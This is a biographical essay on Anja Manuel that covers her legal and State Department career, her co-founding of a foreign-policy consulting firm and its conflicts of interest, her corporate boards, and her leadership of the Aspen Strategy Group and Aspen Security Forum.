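# Anja Manuel: her career in law, diplomacy, consulting and security policy

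## How did Manuel come to work at the State Department, and what did she do there?

Anja Manuel is an American lawyer, consultant and former State Department official. She directs the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan foreign policy forum, and the Aspen Security Forum, a public conference on national security. She also co-founded a consulting firm with Condoleezza Rice, Stephen Hadley and Robert Gates, all former senior officials. Her career is an example of how people in American foreign policy move between law, government, business and public debate, often alongside the same colleagues.

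Most published accounts of Manuel's career repeat one short biography, which employers, company boards and conference organizers have reprinted with small changes. Readers can check it against a few documents from the time, notably a Supreme Court filing and three pieces she co-wrote on the Afghan army.

### Education, banking and law

When Manuel joined its board, the health company Hims & Hers (2024) listed her degrees, without years, as a BA and an MA in international relations, with distinction, from Stanford and a law degree, cum laude, from Harvard. Fintool's *Anja Manuel*, an automated digest of company filings, gives her Stanford subject as International Policy Studies, but the Hims & Hers announcement is probably more reliable.

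Manuel began her career as an investment banker at Salomon Brothers, a Wall Street firm. She worked in London, according to CISAC's *Anja Manuel*, her page at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Stanford's *Anja Manuel*, an undated event notice, adds that she worked on mergers and privatizations in Germany and Eastern Europe.

From 2001 to 2005, according to the same notice, she practiced law at Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, a Washington firm that became WilmerHale through a merger in 2004. She worked on international litigation and arbitration, corruption cases and congressional investigations, with matters in China, India, Latin America and Africa. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, also mentions corporate governance work for special committees, which are groups of directors that a company's board appoints to handle a sensitive matter apart from management.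 Her clients included the German Economy Foundation Initiative, according to Stanford. This business group wanted to create a foundation to compensate people Germany had used as forced labor in the Second World War.

Court papers confirm that Manuel also worked on a campaign finance case. In May 2003 a federal district court struck down parts of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, which restricted "soft money" (donations to parties that escaped the federal limits) and election advertising by corporations and unions. Six members of Congress who had intervened to defend the act, among them Senators John McCain and Russell Feingold, appealed to the Supreme Court. In *Jurisdictional Statement*, their lawyers, Witten, Waxman and colleagues, argued that the act mostly restored older safeguards against corruption that parties and donors had learned to get around. The front cover names six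 Wilmer lawyers, and the inside cover lists "Anja L. Manuel" among others from the firm, about where one would expect a junior member of a large team. The Court upheld most of the act that December.

### The Afghan army article

Manuel had been at the firm for about a year when she and P. W. Singer, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *A New Model Afghan Army* in the July/August 2002 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. American forces and their Afghan allies had driven the Taliban from power some months earlier. Manuel and Singer (2002) noted that the invasion had suspended a 23-year civil war without disarming the people who had fought it. They argued that nothing matters more for lasting peace after a civil war than demobilizing the warring parties and bringing them into one army.

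They drew their evidence from other wars. Mozambique's 1992 peace agreement set the size and command structure of the new army in advance, and in South Africa military researchers from both sides spent months planning a joint force. In Angola, Bosnia, Cambodia and Kosovo, negotiators settled only the outlines. Quarrels over the details later slowed or stopped the process, and Angola went back to war for another decade. At the time of writing, the Afghan factions had met only once, for a single day, to discuss their future army.

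The analysis rests on the idea of "spoilers", local parties able to wreck a peace. Limited spoilers distrust the promises made to them and want guarantees. They included many Afghans, especially the Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group, who saw Tajiks from the Northern Alliance holding the key ministries in Kabul. Greedy spoilers, such as the regional warlords, want as large a share as they can get. The warlords had private troops and income from trade and smuggling routes. Manuel and Singer classed the Taliban and al Qaeda as total spoilers, who will fight any settlement.

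They thought each plan then under discussion would fail with at least one of these groups. The interim defense minister, Muhammad Fahim Khan, wanted 200,000 troops drawn from all the militias, almost twice the size of Afghanistan's Soviet-era army. The state could not pay for that, and in Mozambique, which the article also treats as a model of planning, unpaid soldiers in an oversized army had revolted. American planners favored about 60,000 troops under strict central control. Pashtuns and warlords would have seen such a force as a tool of the Tajiks, with some reason, because about 90 of the roughly 100 generals Fahim had appointed were Tajiks from one valley. A lightly armed national guard like Costa Rica's would have alarmed nobody, but the Taliban could have outgunned it.

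Manuel and Singer proposed a professional army of about 30,000 soldiers in six brigades, with recruits from every province training together in mixed units. The brigades would be based near the main cities, and their commanders would rotate so that none formed strong local ties. Each province would also have a guard made up of its existing militias. Local authorities would command the guards and Kabul would pay most or all of the cost, so that warlords would keep their funding and political influence only while their men kept the peace. American and other foreign officers would serve at first as seconds-in-command. Manuel and Singer also asked Washington to double its proposed military aid to $100 million, to put the separate militias it was training to fight al Qaeda under Afghan command, and to consider hiring a private military firm to run the training programs as a single program.

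The bargain with the warlords seems to be the weakest part of the proposal. The government would be paying men it did not command, and the threat to stop paying would restrain them only if it had its own revenue and troops who could deal with the consequences. The proposal included foreign officers and a suggestion that the militias put their heavy weapons in storage, which addressed some of the difficulty. But those safeguards needed a steady foreign presence in the provinces, and Washington was then resisting any extension of the international peacekeeping force beyond Kabul.

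Manuel and Singer returned to the subject twice. In *Postscript* (December 2002), they reported that American and French trainers had produced only about 1,600 soldiers in six months, and that roughly a third of recruits quit because of low pay and unrepresentative leadership. The Afghan government still meant to build an army of 70,000 and to disarm the warlords completely within a year. Manuel and Singer thought this highly optimistic and worried that the United States was about to repeat the mistake in Iraq by removing a regime with no plan for what came next.

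By September 2004 the Afghan army had improved, but disarmament had not. Manuel and Singer (2004), in *Arming Kabul, Disarming Cabals*, counted about 14,000 troops, each with about three months of training. The army had sent 1,500 of them to stop factional fighting around Herat, in the west, and many Afghans welcomed the soldiers with flowers. But desertion continued, and the army avoided direct fights with the militias, which outnumbered it by at least five to one on the most conservative estimates. That ratio implies about 70,000 militiamen, while the earlier postscript had mentioned estimates of 700,000. The tenfold gap suggests how little anyone knew about the forces that were supposed to disarm. Manuel and Singer noted that donors and the Afghan government had chosen full demilitarization over provincial guards, and that the effort had largely stalled.

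The army eventually grew well past 70,000 with American money and air support. It fell apart within weeks in the summer of 2021, as American forces left and the Taliban took Kabul. The collapse fits the paper's warning about a large central force that the Afghan state could not afford. It is weaker evidence for the paper's alternative, a small army with provincial guards attached, because no government tried it and the American withdrawal would have strained an army of any design.

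### Special assistant to Nicholas Burns

In 2005, Manuel left the firm to become special assistant to R. Nicholas Burns at the State Department. A special assistant is a staff aide who follows an assigned set of countries or issues for a senior official. Burns, a career diplomat who had been ambassador to Greece and to NATO, was then Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs, the senior official who oversees the department's regional bureaus and its day-to-day diplomacy. He later became ambassador to China, and he ran the Aspen Strategy Group before Manuel did.

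Her biographies do not explain how Burns came to choose her. The most likely reason is that she had published detailed articles on Afghanistan, a country in his portfolio. Her experience of congressional investigations as a lawyer would also have been useful, because his office was about to ask Congress to change the law. This explanation is only an inference from the timing.

The biographies also differ on what she covered. An older version of the Aspen Security Forum's *Anja Manuel* listed her as responsible for "South Asia Policy", as did ChinaFile in 2021. The Department of Defense's *Anja Manuel Biography*, prepared for 2021–2022 when she sat on a board of outside advisers to the Pentagon, used "Asia policy", as do the current pages of CISAC and the Aspen Security Forum. The narrower version is probably more accurate. Only Stanford's notice itemizes her duties, which were South Asia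 policy, outreach to Congress and legal matters, and it lists India, Afghanistan and Pakistan as the countries, with nothing on China, Japan or Southeast Asia.

Several of these pages call her a former diplomat. The only State Department position they name is special assistant, so "diplomat" presumably refers to that job.

### The nuclear agreement with India

The largest South Asian project in Burns's office in those years was an agreement to open civilian nuclear trade with India. India had been shut out of that trade since 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device built partly from American and Canadian imports meant for peaceful use, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five states forgo nuclear weapons. American law therefore stood in the way of selling India reactors or fuel, as did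 the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate their nuclear exports.

On July 18, 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in Washington that they would try to end this. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The United States would seek changes in law and international practice to let trade begin.

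Burns (2005), in *On the U.S. and India*, explained the reasoning to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that November. The administration would not recognize India as a nuclear weapons state, because that would undermine the treaty, and India would clearly never give up its weapons to join. Thirty years of isolation had left Washington with no real influence over Indian nuclear practices. India had meanwhile kept its technology from spreading to other countries, and Burns thought engagement was more likely to bring its practices up to international standards. He also promised American sales and lower emissions from Indian power stations. He said nothing could go ahead without Congress, and advised against asking for a vote until India had a credible plan for separating its facilities.

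That plan took eight months of talks, which ended on the morning of March 2, 2006, while Bush was in New Delhi. Burns explained the terms to reporters that afternoon, in the American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs Nick Burns* (2006). India would put most of its power reactors, with about 65 percent of its nuclear generating capacity, under permanent IAEA inspection in stages between 2006 and 2014. Any civilian reactors it built later would also be inspected, including breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. India also reaffirmed its moratorium on nuclear tests.

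Reporters asked Burns whether the deal limited the number of weapons India could make. He answered that it would have no effect on the weapons program, and that India remained free to build more reactors for military use. Opponents concluded that imported fuel for the power stations would leave more of India's own uranium for bombs. Burns also insisted that the United States had not formally recognized India as a nuclear weapons state and would offer the same terms to no other country. In a later case study based on the negotiating record and interviews, Warburg judged that the accord had granted that recognition in practice. This seems hard to dispute, since India gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its arsenal.

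Congress then passed the Hyde Act, which made an exception for India in American nuclear export law, and Bush signed it on December 18, 2006, according to the State Department's *Other Releases*. The two governments still needed a detailed treaty-like text, known as a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one. About five issues were still open in February 2007, according to Arms Control Today's *Slow Start in 2007 for U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007). India objected to a clause that would end trade if it tested another nuclear weapon, and it wanted advance permission to reprocess spent American fuel, a step that separates out plutonium. Burns and the Indian foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, spent four days on the text in Washington in July, according to the Indian Embassy (2007), and the United States published it on August 3.

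The IAEA, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Congress, which had to vote again, all gave their approval in 2008. Rice and her Indian counterpart, Pranab Mukherjee, signed the agreement on October 10 of that year (State Department, *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews*). In his memoir *Forging Trust with India*, Mulford (2024), the American ambassador in New Delhi at the time, credits the deal with transforming relations but concedes that the two countries have yet to realize its potential in nuclear energy.

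### What Manuel contributed

Burns's role is well documented. He told the Senate that he had negotiated the July 2005 agreement and remained the principal negotiator. In Scoop's *Burns Remarks With Ambassador David C. Mulford* (2006), Mulford credited him with leading the effort for 18 months. Others also had visible roles. Hadley, then national security advisor, sat with Burns and the Indians until around midnight before the March announcement. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a Washington research institute, lent its India specialist Ashley Tellis to Burns as a senior adviser for two months that winter. In a July 2007 briefing, which a reader reposted in the online forum thread *Indian Nuclear News & Discussion* (2007), Burns praised a team of expert negotiators under Dick Stratford.

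The evidence for Manuel's role is her own biography. Stanford's notice says that she was "part of the negotiating team", that she helped to get the accord through Congress, and that she was "extensively involved" in policy toward Afghanistan and Pakistan. Sharma introduced her as a veteran of many tough negotiations between India and the United States in *India, US Are Looking Over Their Shoulders At Beijing*, an interview for the Indian magazine *Outlook*, but such introductions usually draw on what the guest supplies.

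All of this is plausible. Burns described extensive briefings for House and Senate staff as early as 2005, and an aide responsible for India, Congress and legal questions would naturally have worked on them. But being on the "negotiating team" could mean anything from arguing a clause across the table to preparing the papers for someone who did. Manuel was back in private practice by late 2007, before the suppliers' decision and the final vote in Congress, so the law she helped get through Congress must be the Hyde Act of 2006.

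Manuel returned to WilmerHale and was still there in 2009, when news emerged that Rice and Hadley were starting a consulting firm. Rice's chief of staff, Colby Cooper, sent a statement to Talking Points Memo, a political news site, naming Manuel as a co-founder and describing her as Burns's former special assistant. That confirms her title and superior from a source other than Manuel, though Cooper worked for her co-founder.

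## What does the consulting firm she co-founded do?

The RiceHadley Group advises companies on foreign governments and markets, and on where American policy is heading. In 2009, Cooper told Talking Points Memo that the firm was small and would help American companies abroad, especially in China, India, Brazil and the Middle East. Rice had been secretary of state and Hadley national security advisor until January of that year. Manuel was the only one of the three founders who had not held a senior government post.

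### From RiceHadley to Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel

Hadley had worked under this business model before, and it was familiar in Washington. According to Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel's *Mr. Stephen J. Hadley*, he was a principal from 1993 to 2001 in the Scowcroft Group, the consulting firm of Brent Scowcroft, an earlier national security advisor. He was also a partner in a law firm in those years, where his work included export controls and foreign investment in American national security companies.

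In September 2011 the RiceHadley Group formed a partnership with APCO Worldwide, a public affairs company. O'Dwyer's, a public relations trade publication, reported that Hadley pointed to APCO's staff in 20 countries and that Rice saw a chance to widen the firm's scope. APCO's chief executive, Margery Kraus, wanted to strengthen what she called "business diplomacy", or helping clients with political risks abroad. Hadley and Manuel also became senior counselors in APCO's Global Political Strategies group, whose chairman, according to PRovoke Media, was Bill Richardson, a former governor of New Mexico and ambassador to the United Nations. Manuel's current biographies do not mention APCO, so the arrangement was probably a minor part of her career.

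Robert Gates, who had been secretary of defense under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, joined in 2012, and the firm became RiceHadleyGates. HuffPost noted that his service under presidents of both parties gave a Republican firm bipartisan credentials, which matter in international business because partisanship can alienate allies a client needs.

Press accounts of the time often left Manuel out. HuffPost described a firm of three former Bush officials, and a trade report on Iraqi oil the following year listed three principals, not including her. But she spoke for the firm in *Fortune* in December 2012 as a founding partner, and by 2017 Ripple, a payments company that had just made her a director, described her as the firm's managing partner. She probably ran much of the firm day to day while her better-known partners attracted the clients.

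The firm later added her name and became Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, though the exact date is uncertain. Ripple still used the old name in September 2017, and Hims & Hers used the new one when it announced her appointment to its board in May 2024.

### What clients pay for

When the firm was still called RiceHadleyGates, it drew up a list of past work to show prospective clients. The list doesn't name clients but is unusually specific about the services.

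Some clients wanted to meet the officials who could decide their case. In Pakistan, the firm met senior officials to keep a client's business from being "unfairly shut down". In Japan, it supported an acquisition so politically sensitive that it required negotiations with the government at all levels. The firm's people joined the client's strategy team and traveled with the chief executive to meet high-ranking officials. The firm arranged similar meetings for other executives in the Gulf, Israel, China, South Africa, Australia and Europe and, if they asked, went along to advise them.

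Other clients wanted advice. RiceHadleyGates worked with a venture capital firm's senior lawyer on a procedure for vetting foreign limited partners, the outside investors who put money into a fund but do not manage it, so that the fund could avoid money that might damage its reputation or cause political trouble later. It also advised a technology company that wanted to expand in China on policy and regulation there, and suggested ways to raise the company's profile in the country, such as joining certain charitable or educational advisory boards.

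Clients could also get regular updates on the partners' travels. The listed examples are meetings with Angela Merkel, then chancellor of Germany, President Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Turkey, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia, and Mohammed bin Zayed of the United Arab Emirates. Few companies could buy such a briefing elsewhere, but it is hard to judge how much it added to what a good newspaper reported, since leaders tend to be careful in front of visitors who advise corporations. The partners also gave speeches and hosted small dinners for clients' most important customers.

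Khosla Ventures, a Silicon Valley investor in clean energy and technology start-ups, is one of the few clients the firm has named. It hired the firm in December 2012 to advise the companies in its portfolio. The *Fortune* article *Khosla Ventures teams up with Condoleezza Rice* (Akhtar, 2012) traces the deal to the board of KiOR, a clean energy company that Khosla controlled, where Rice had served with Samir Kaul, a Khosla partner. Talks about a wider arrangement began late that summer. Party politics do not seem to have mattered much. Vinod Khosla, the fund's founder, had given 86 percent of his campaign donations since 1996 to Democrats.

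Manuel told Akhtar that the firm generally advised chief executives and top managers on understanding and entering foreign markets, and helped them with national security and public policy problems. It had recently helped one client expand into ten African countries and advised another on India's strict internet laws. She also said that the partners all came from business backgrounds, citing her own time in investment banking and Rice's seats on the boards of Chevron and Hewlett-Packard. That description fit Gates less well, since he had spent most of his career at the CIA and in other government posts.

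The firm still depends heavily on its four principals. The staff page of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel profiles seven employees, three of whom are chief of staff or assistant to one or more of the principals. Among the others, Janet Eom manages the technology and venture capital clients, and Leo Carter works on overseas investment, US-China trade, and technology policy. Stefanie Hausheer Ali is a Middle East specialist who came from the Atlantic Council, a think tank where Hadley helps lead the board.

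These specialties suggest that the firm's work has changed along with American policy. In 2009 Cooper described it as a firm that would help companies do business in emerging markets. Clients with interests in China now also need to know what Washington will let them sell, buy or invest in, and former American officials are at least as well placed to advise on that as on emerging markets.

### Manuel's company boards

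Manuel herself has also sat on the boards of several companies. Directors oversee management on behalf of shareholders, so they have legal duties that consultants do not.

Her longest current appointment is at Ripple, a private company that moves money across borders using a blockchain, a digital ledger shared among many computers. Ripple named her an adviser in March 2015, and in the announcement she called its system "one of the most innovative technologies I have seen" (Ripple Labs, 2015). She joined the board in August 2017, and the appointment became public early the next month (Mizrahi, 2017, *Former US State Department Asia Expert Anja Manuel Joins Ripple Board*). Chris Larsen, Ripple's executive chairman, said her experience in foreign policy and international business had already been valuable as the company expanded. Because Ripple is private, it does not have to publish what it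 pays its directors.

She was a director of Overseas Shipholding Group, a publicly traded tanker company, from June 2017 to June 2023. The dates come from Hims & Hers' *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), which misprints the company's name as "Overseas Shipping Group".

Manuel became a director of Hims & Hers, a public company that sells health and wellness products online, in April 2024. She sits on its audit and risk committees, and the company considers her independent of management. For 2025, she received $54,000 in cash and $186,931 in stock, a total of $240,931. The other directors' fees suggest that her cash pay consisted of a $40,000 base fee, $10,000 for the audit committee and $4,000 for the risk committee.

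The stock comes as restricted stock units, which give a director shares later if she stays on the board. Hims & Hers sets the annual award at a nominal $200,000, and new directors can also receive a first award of $400,000 spread over three years. Manuel held 23,736 of these units at the end of 2025. In April 2026 the company nominated her for another year, citing her experience in government relations, regulation, foreign policy, technology policy and international markets.

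Her other company roles are less well documented. Ripple's 2017 announcement lists her as a director of Flexport, a start-up that handles import and export shipments. The Aspen Security Forum lists Flexport and another company, Synapse, among her boards and advisory boards, without distinguishing between the two or giving dates.

The forum's biography also lists her as a member of the Secure Innovation Advisory Board at Applied Materials, which makes equipment for manufacturing computer chips. The board's name suggests that it advises the company on protecting its technology, but the biography does not specify what the board does, when she joined or whether its members are paid. Advisory boards normally have no vote on how a company is run, so this role is probably more limited than her directorships.

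### Conflicts of interest

Companies affected by government policy pay Manuel and her partners for advice. The partners also speak and write about that policy and sometimes advise the government on it. Their time in office qualifies them for both kinds of work. Companies have good reasons to want advice from former officials, who can lawfully sell it. But people who read the partners' articles or hear their recommendations often cannot tell whether a client has a stake in the subject.

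Lobbyists who press federal officials on a client's behalf generally have to register and name the client. This rule does not cover advice to executives or meetings with foreign officials, which make up most of the work the firm lists, so the firm can keep those clients confidential.

The best-documented dispute over the firm's clients concerns the oil company ExxonMobil. An unnamed source in Iraq Oil Report's *Exxon hires ex-U.S. officials to navigate Iraq* said Rice and Hadley had been advising Exxon on Iraq and the wider region since at least 2011. In October 2011, Exxon signed deals with the semi-autonomous Kurdish government in northern Iraq, which was in a territorial dispute with Baghdad. The deals caused difficulties for Exxon and the United States.

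After the 2016 election, Vice President-elect Mike Pence asked Rice and Hadley to suggest candidates for secretary of state. Salon's *Rex Tillerson's name was suggested to Donald Trump by three establishment Republicans* (2016), which relied on a CNN report, describes how they and Gates settled on Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson. They thought Trump needed someone outside the foreign policy establishment. Rice and Hadley had worked with Tillerson at Exxon, and they valued his international business experience and knowledge of the Middle East. A transition official told the *Washington Post* that Gates was the first to raise the name with Trump, at a meeting in Trump Tower.

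On December 12, the day before Trump announced his choice, Politico reported that Exxon was a client of the firm and wrote that Tillerson's prominent supporters had "a financial stake in the outcome". Rice and the firm did not answer its requests for comment. ThinkProgress' *Condi Rice endorses Exxon CEO for Secretary of State* then criticized Rice for publicly endorsing Tillerson without mentioning the business relationship. *Supporters Of Rex Tillerson, Trump's Pick For State, Have Exxon Ties*, from the liberal watchdog Media Matters, mainly criticized the news media. It found that most of the coverage it reviewed presented Rice and Gates as credible references and left out their ties to Exxon, though the *Los Angeles Times* had mentioned that Rice's firm worked for the company.

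Gates did disclose the connection in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Gates, Rice praise Tillerson pick*. He called ExxonMobil "one of many clients" and said he had met Tillerson years earlier through the Boy Scouts, which both men had helped to lead. The American Presidency Project's *What They Are Saying* shows that Trump's transition team left out the disclosure when it circulated Gates's endorsement alongside those of Rice and Hadley. Gates then introduced Tillerson at his confirmation hearing on January 11, 2017. The transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nomination of Rex Tillerson to be Secretary of State* (2017) shows that he spoke again about the Boy Scouts but did not mention the firm in his introduction.

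The complaint about disclosure is stronger than the complaint about money. Senators and viewers were deciding how much to trust Rice's judgment of Tillerson, and the firm's consulting contract with his company was relevant to that decision. The reports do not show that the partners recommended him for profit, or that the firm earned anything from his appointment. Exxon might have gained from having its former chief at the State Department, and might have kept paying the firm for advice out of gratitude. But Tillerson had to leave Exxon to take the job, so the firm was also helping to remove its best contact there.

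As a partner, Manuel presumably shared in the firm's income, including whatever Exxon paid, but ThinkProgress and Media Matters do not mention her in their accounts of the Exxon work and the recommendation.

Her own role at Applied Materials raises a similar question. The company's products are used to make virtually every new chip, according to *Mario Palacios, Applied Materials*, a speaker biography from SEMI, the industry's trade association, and it employs a head of trade policy in Washington whose brief includes market access and national security. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, an important market for the company. Manuel comments publicly on technology competition with China, so her readers have an interest in knowing about the role.

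Manuel advises Applied Materials, which is a reason to read her arguments about chip exports with some care but is not evidence that they are insincere. The direction of any bias is unclear from this role, because the company would presumably like fewer limits on its own sales but could also gain from stricter controls if they bound its foreign competitors equally.

Manuel is open about her corporate positions. Her Aspen Security Forum biography lists her consulting firm and the companies whose boards she sits on, Ripple, Hims & Hers and Applied Materials. It does not name the firm's clients, so readers can compare her views with the interests of those three companies but usually not with those of the clients.

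## What does she do at the Aspen Strategy Group and the Aspen Security Forum?

Alongside her consulting, Manuel heads two programs at the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit known for its conferences in Aspen, Colorado. The Aspen Strategy Group has a fixed membership that meets for private discussion. At the Aspen Security Forum, officials, executives and scholars speak publicly, usually in interviews with journalists.

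### The Strategy Group

In the 1970s the institute held an annual conference for scientists working on arms control. According to Wikipedia's *Aspen Strategy Group*, the conference grew into the Strategy Group, which became an official program in 1984. Manuel names Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, and Brent Scowcroft as the founders. In a June 2026 message (Aspen Security Forum, 2026), she wrote that they thought the Rockies could give serious people some distance from the noise.

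The members are current and former policymakers, academics, journalists and business leaders. They meet each summer for a workshop in Aspen, and some then publish papers on its theme. The 2026 workshop covered the Western Hemisphere, and the Aspen Strategy Group released the papers with a comment from Manuel that the United States needs a clear strategy for its home region.

The Aspen Strategy Group's work on China covers technology, including AI. Rice, Burns and Manuel introduced the group's *Meeting China Anew*, a collection on the political, economic, military and technological sides of the rivalry with China. It probably came from the 2025 workshop, since Burns had returned from his post in Beijing only that January. The contributors included Anne Neuberger, who had handled cyber and emerging technologies at the Biden White House, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs.

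The group also runs Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Track II Dialogues* lists talks with India from 2002, with Brazil from 2014 and with Europeans from 2018. Their stated purpose is to maintain personal contact when governments find it hard to talk honestly.

The Aspen Strategy Group's China dialogue began in June 2013 with the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, and with President Xi Jinping's explicit endorsement, according to the group's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*. The two sides met again in December 2014 and then not for nine years, while relations between the governments became much worse. China's pandemic border controls explain only part of the gap. The talks resumed in San Francisco in November 2023, the month Xi met President Joe Biden nearby,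 and continued in Beijing in April 2024. Both meetings took place under Manuel's direction, but the timing suggests that the dialogue followed the official thaw.

The group does not mention AI in its descriptions of the dialogues. The subject may well have come up in San Francisco, because Biden and Xi agreed that month to open government talks on it.

The China dialogue also has a stated preference for diplomacy over "containment and confrontation", which is in tension with some of what Manuel says elsewhere. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2025), she argued at a Washington event in December 2025 that the United States and its allies should deny China the most advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, but she limited this to a few "chokepoint" technologies. Her Chinese counterparts would probably still consider this containment.

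### The Security Forum

The Forum began in a different part of the institute, the Homeland Security Program. Clark Ervin joined the institute in 2005 to found the program and already had ideas for a security conference, according to Security Magazine. The first Forum took place in 2010. Ervin's program still presented the 2015 Forum, in partnership with CNN, but by July 2020 the Strategy Group was announcing the speakers, according to Intelligence Community News, so the handover happened between 2015 and 2020.

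The main Forum takes place over four days in July, with a shorter Washington edition in December. The institute posts videos and transcripts of most sessions. The summer event will move to Napa, California, in 2027.

A third activity, the Rising Leaders Program, began in 2021. Young professionals from government, the military, business, universities and the press spend a year in the program, attending the Forum and meeting senior figures privately. At the Washington edition in December 2025, for example, they talked with the writer Anne Applebaum about her book on autocracy and with Susan Schwab, a former US trade representative, about trade policy.

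### Her appointment and her duties

Burns took over the Strategy Group in July 2009, when its director, Kurt Campbell, left for the State Department, according to the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Strategy Group Welcomes Nicholas Burns* (2009). By April 2020 Burns was executive director and Manuel was director under him. Her exact starting date is uncertain.

Manuel succeeded Nicholas Burns as executive director on December 22, 2021, when he stepped down to become ambassador to China. The Aspen Institute's *Nicholas Burns Stepping Down as Executive Director of the Aspen Strategy Group* (2021) announced both changes. Her Department of Defense biography for 2021–2022 lists her as "Director", most likely because it was written before that day. Burns has since returned as co-chair, alongside Rice. Niamh King, the current director, closes the Forum with Manuel and moderates some of its panels.

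Manuel opens and closes the Forum, interviews some of the guests and sits on panels. Before each summer Forum she sends participants a letter that sets out its themes, and she and the co-chairs sign the introductions to the Strategy Group's papers. The post also involves fundraising, because the Forum depends on sponsors and the staff approach them, but it is unclear how much of this Manuel does herself.

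### Business partners, sponsors and speakers

Three of the four principals of Manuel's consulting firm have roles in the Strategy Group. Manuel runs the group, Rice is co-chair and Hadley is a member. The group discloses these ties. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Condoleezza Rice* introduces her as a founding partner of the firm before mentioning that she was secretary of state, and the Aspen Strategy Group's *Stephen Hadley* names all four founders. Rice, Hadley and Manuel all spoke at the 2026 Forum.

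The overlap could benefit the firm because its clients pay for access to policymakers, many of whom come to Aspen every July. A company might hope that hiring the firm would help it get a seat on a panel, or that sponsoring the Forum would please the firm's partners.

The Aspen Strategy Group's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers roughly this situation. Its examples include a staff member's consulting client whom the Forum might approach as a sponsor, a client who wants to speak or become a member, and a client's relative who applies to be a Rising Leader. In each case, the staff member must disclose the connection to the senior managers, stay out of all decisions about that party and not try to influence colleagues.

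These rules are sensible but have gaps. The senior managers are Manuel, King and a deputy, so Manuel would disclose her own conflicts to two people junior to her. The policy covers staff, so it leaves out Rice, as co-chair, and Hadley, as a member. It also does not require public disclosure. Since the firm keeps most of its clients confidential, outsiders cannot check whether any of them sponsored the Forum or spoke there.

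In 2026 the Forum had eight sponsors it called "Premier Partners": Amazon, Anduril, Dow Jones, the Hewlett Foundation, Intel, Microsoft, the Rockefeller Foundation and Vantor, a satellite imagery company. The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* lists a speaker from each of them except Rockefeller, and one from Anthropic, a smaller sponsor. Anduril's speaker was its president, Chris Brose, who is also a member of the Strategy Group.

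The lists of sponsors and speakers match closely enough that a viewer has reason to treat a sponsor's executive as an interested party. The match does not prove that sponsors buy their places. Microsoft and Anduril would be reasonable choices for a security conference even if they gave it no money, and the Forum publishes both lists.

None of the companies on whose boards Manuel sits was a sponsor in 2026.

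### The July 2026 Forum

More than 600 people attended the Forum on July 14–17, 2026, and thousands watched online, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2026). Much of the program dealt with the war between the United States and Iran, the war in Ukraine, trade and energy. Two main-stage sessions had AI in their titles, and the panel on China also discussed the race to lead in AI.

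In her letter beforehand, Manuel described AI as a useful tool that had also become a threat to national security. She added that China "leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies". That figure appears to come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which counts highly cited research papers. China's lead in factories, products or weapons could be larger or smaller, depending on the technology.

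On the China panel, Elizabeth Economy of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, said the second Trump administration had stopped competing with China politically, though she thought the contest in technology, economics and security was still fierce. Burns wanted the United States to compete over frontier technology through NATO and its Asian allies, because it loses leverage when it faces China or Russia alone, according to Russia Matters' *Nicholas Burns at Aspen Security Forum* (2026).

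The best-documented remarks on AI came from two speakers who wanted it to spread faster. David van Weel, the Dutch minister of justice and security, said his country was behind in using AI. He partly blamed people who had frightened the public about it or regulated it too soon. According to the account of the third day in the Aspen Security Forum's *2026 ASF* (2026), Talal Al Kaissi of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, compared the AI race to a sport in which export controls are defense. He argued that a country that only defends will lose, and he wanted American technology to spread abroad with safeguards. The argument suits G42, which has needed Washington's permission to buy advanced American chips.

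Neither AI session included an AI researcher. Besides van Weel and Al Kaissi, the speakers were an Intel lobbyist, the president of the Hewlett Foundation, a retired head of the National Security Agency and Neuberger, who was by then at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They were well qualified to discuss cyberattacks and chip sales, but less qualified to judge how capable or controllable the newest systems are.

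In her welcome to the Forum, Manuel said that the country's 250th anniversary was a reminder that "absolutely nothing is fixed for very long". She sat on a panel about the Indo-Pacific with Rahm Emanuel, a former ambassador to Japan, and Michael Fullilove, who runs an Australian think tank. In a Bloomberg interview during the Forum, she warned of cyberwarfare enabled by AI and said that openly available Chinese models were "nearly as good" as Anthropic's Mythos, according to CISAC's *Entering Era with 'Extreme Cyberwarfare Enabled by AI'*.

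She also interviewed Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative and the most senior serving member of the Trump administration on the program. He said America had to regain its edge in manufacturing but only needed to keep its edge in services. According to the Aspen Security Forum, they also discussed export controls. The agenda identified Manuel as a principal of her firm but did not mention that she also advises Applied Materials, whose sales to China those controls restrict. That role is listed in her biography.

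### The Defense Policy Board

While running the Aspen programs, Manuel also served on the Defense Policy Board, a committee of outsiders that advises senior Pentagon officials on security and defense policy. Her Pentagon biography dates from 2021–2022, and a 2024 Aspen biography lists her as still serving under Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary. Her advice is not public.

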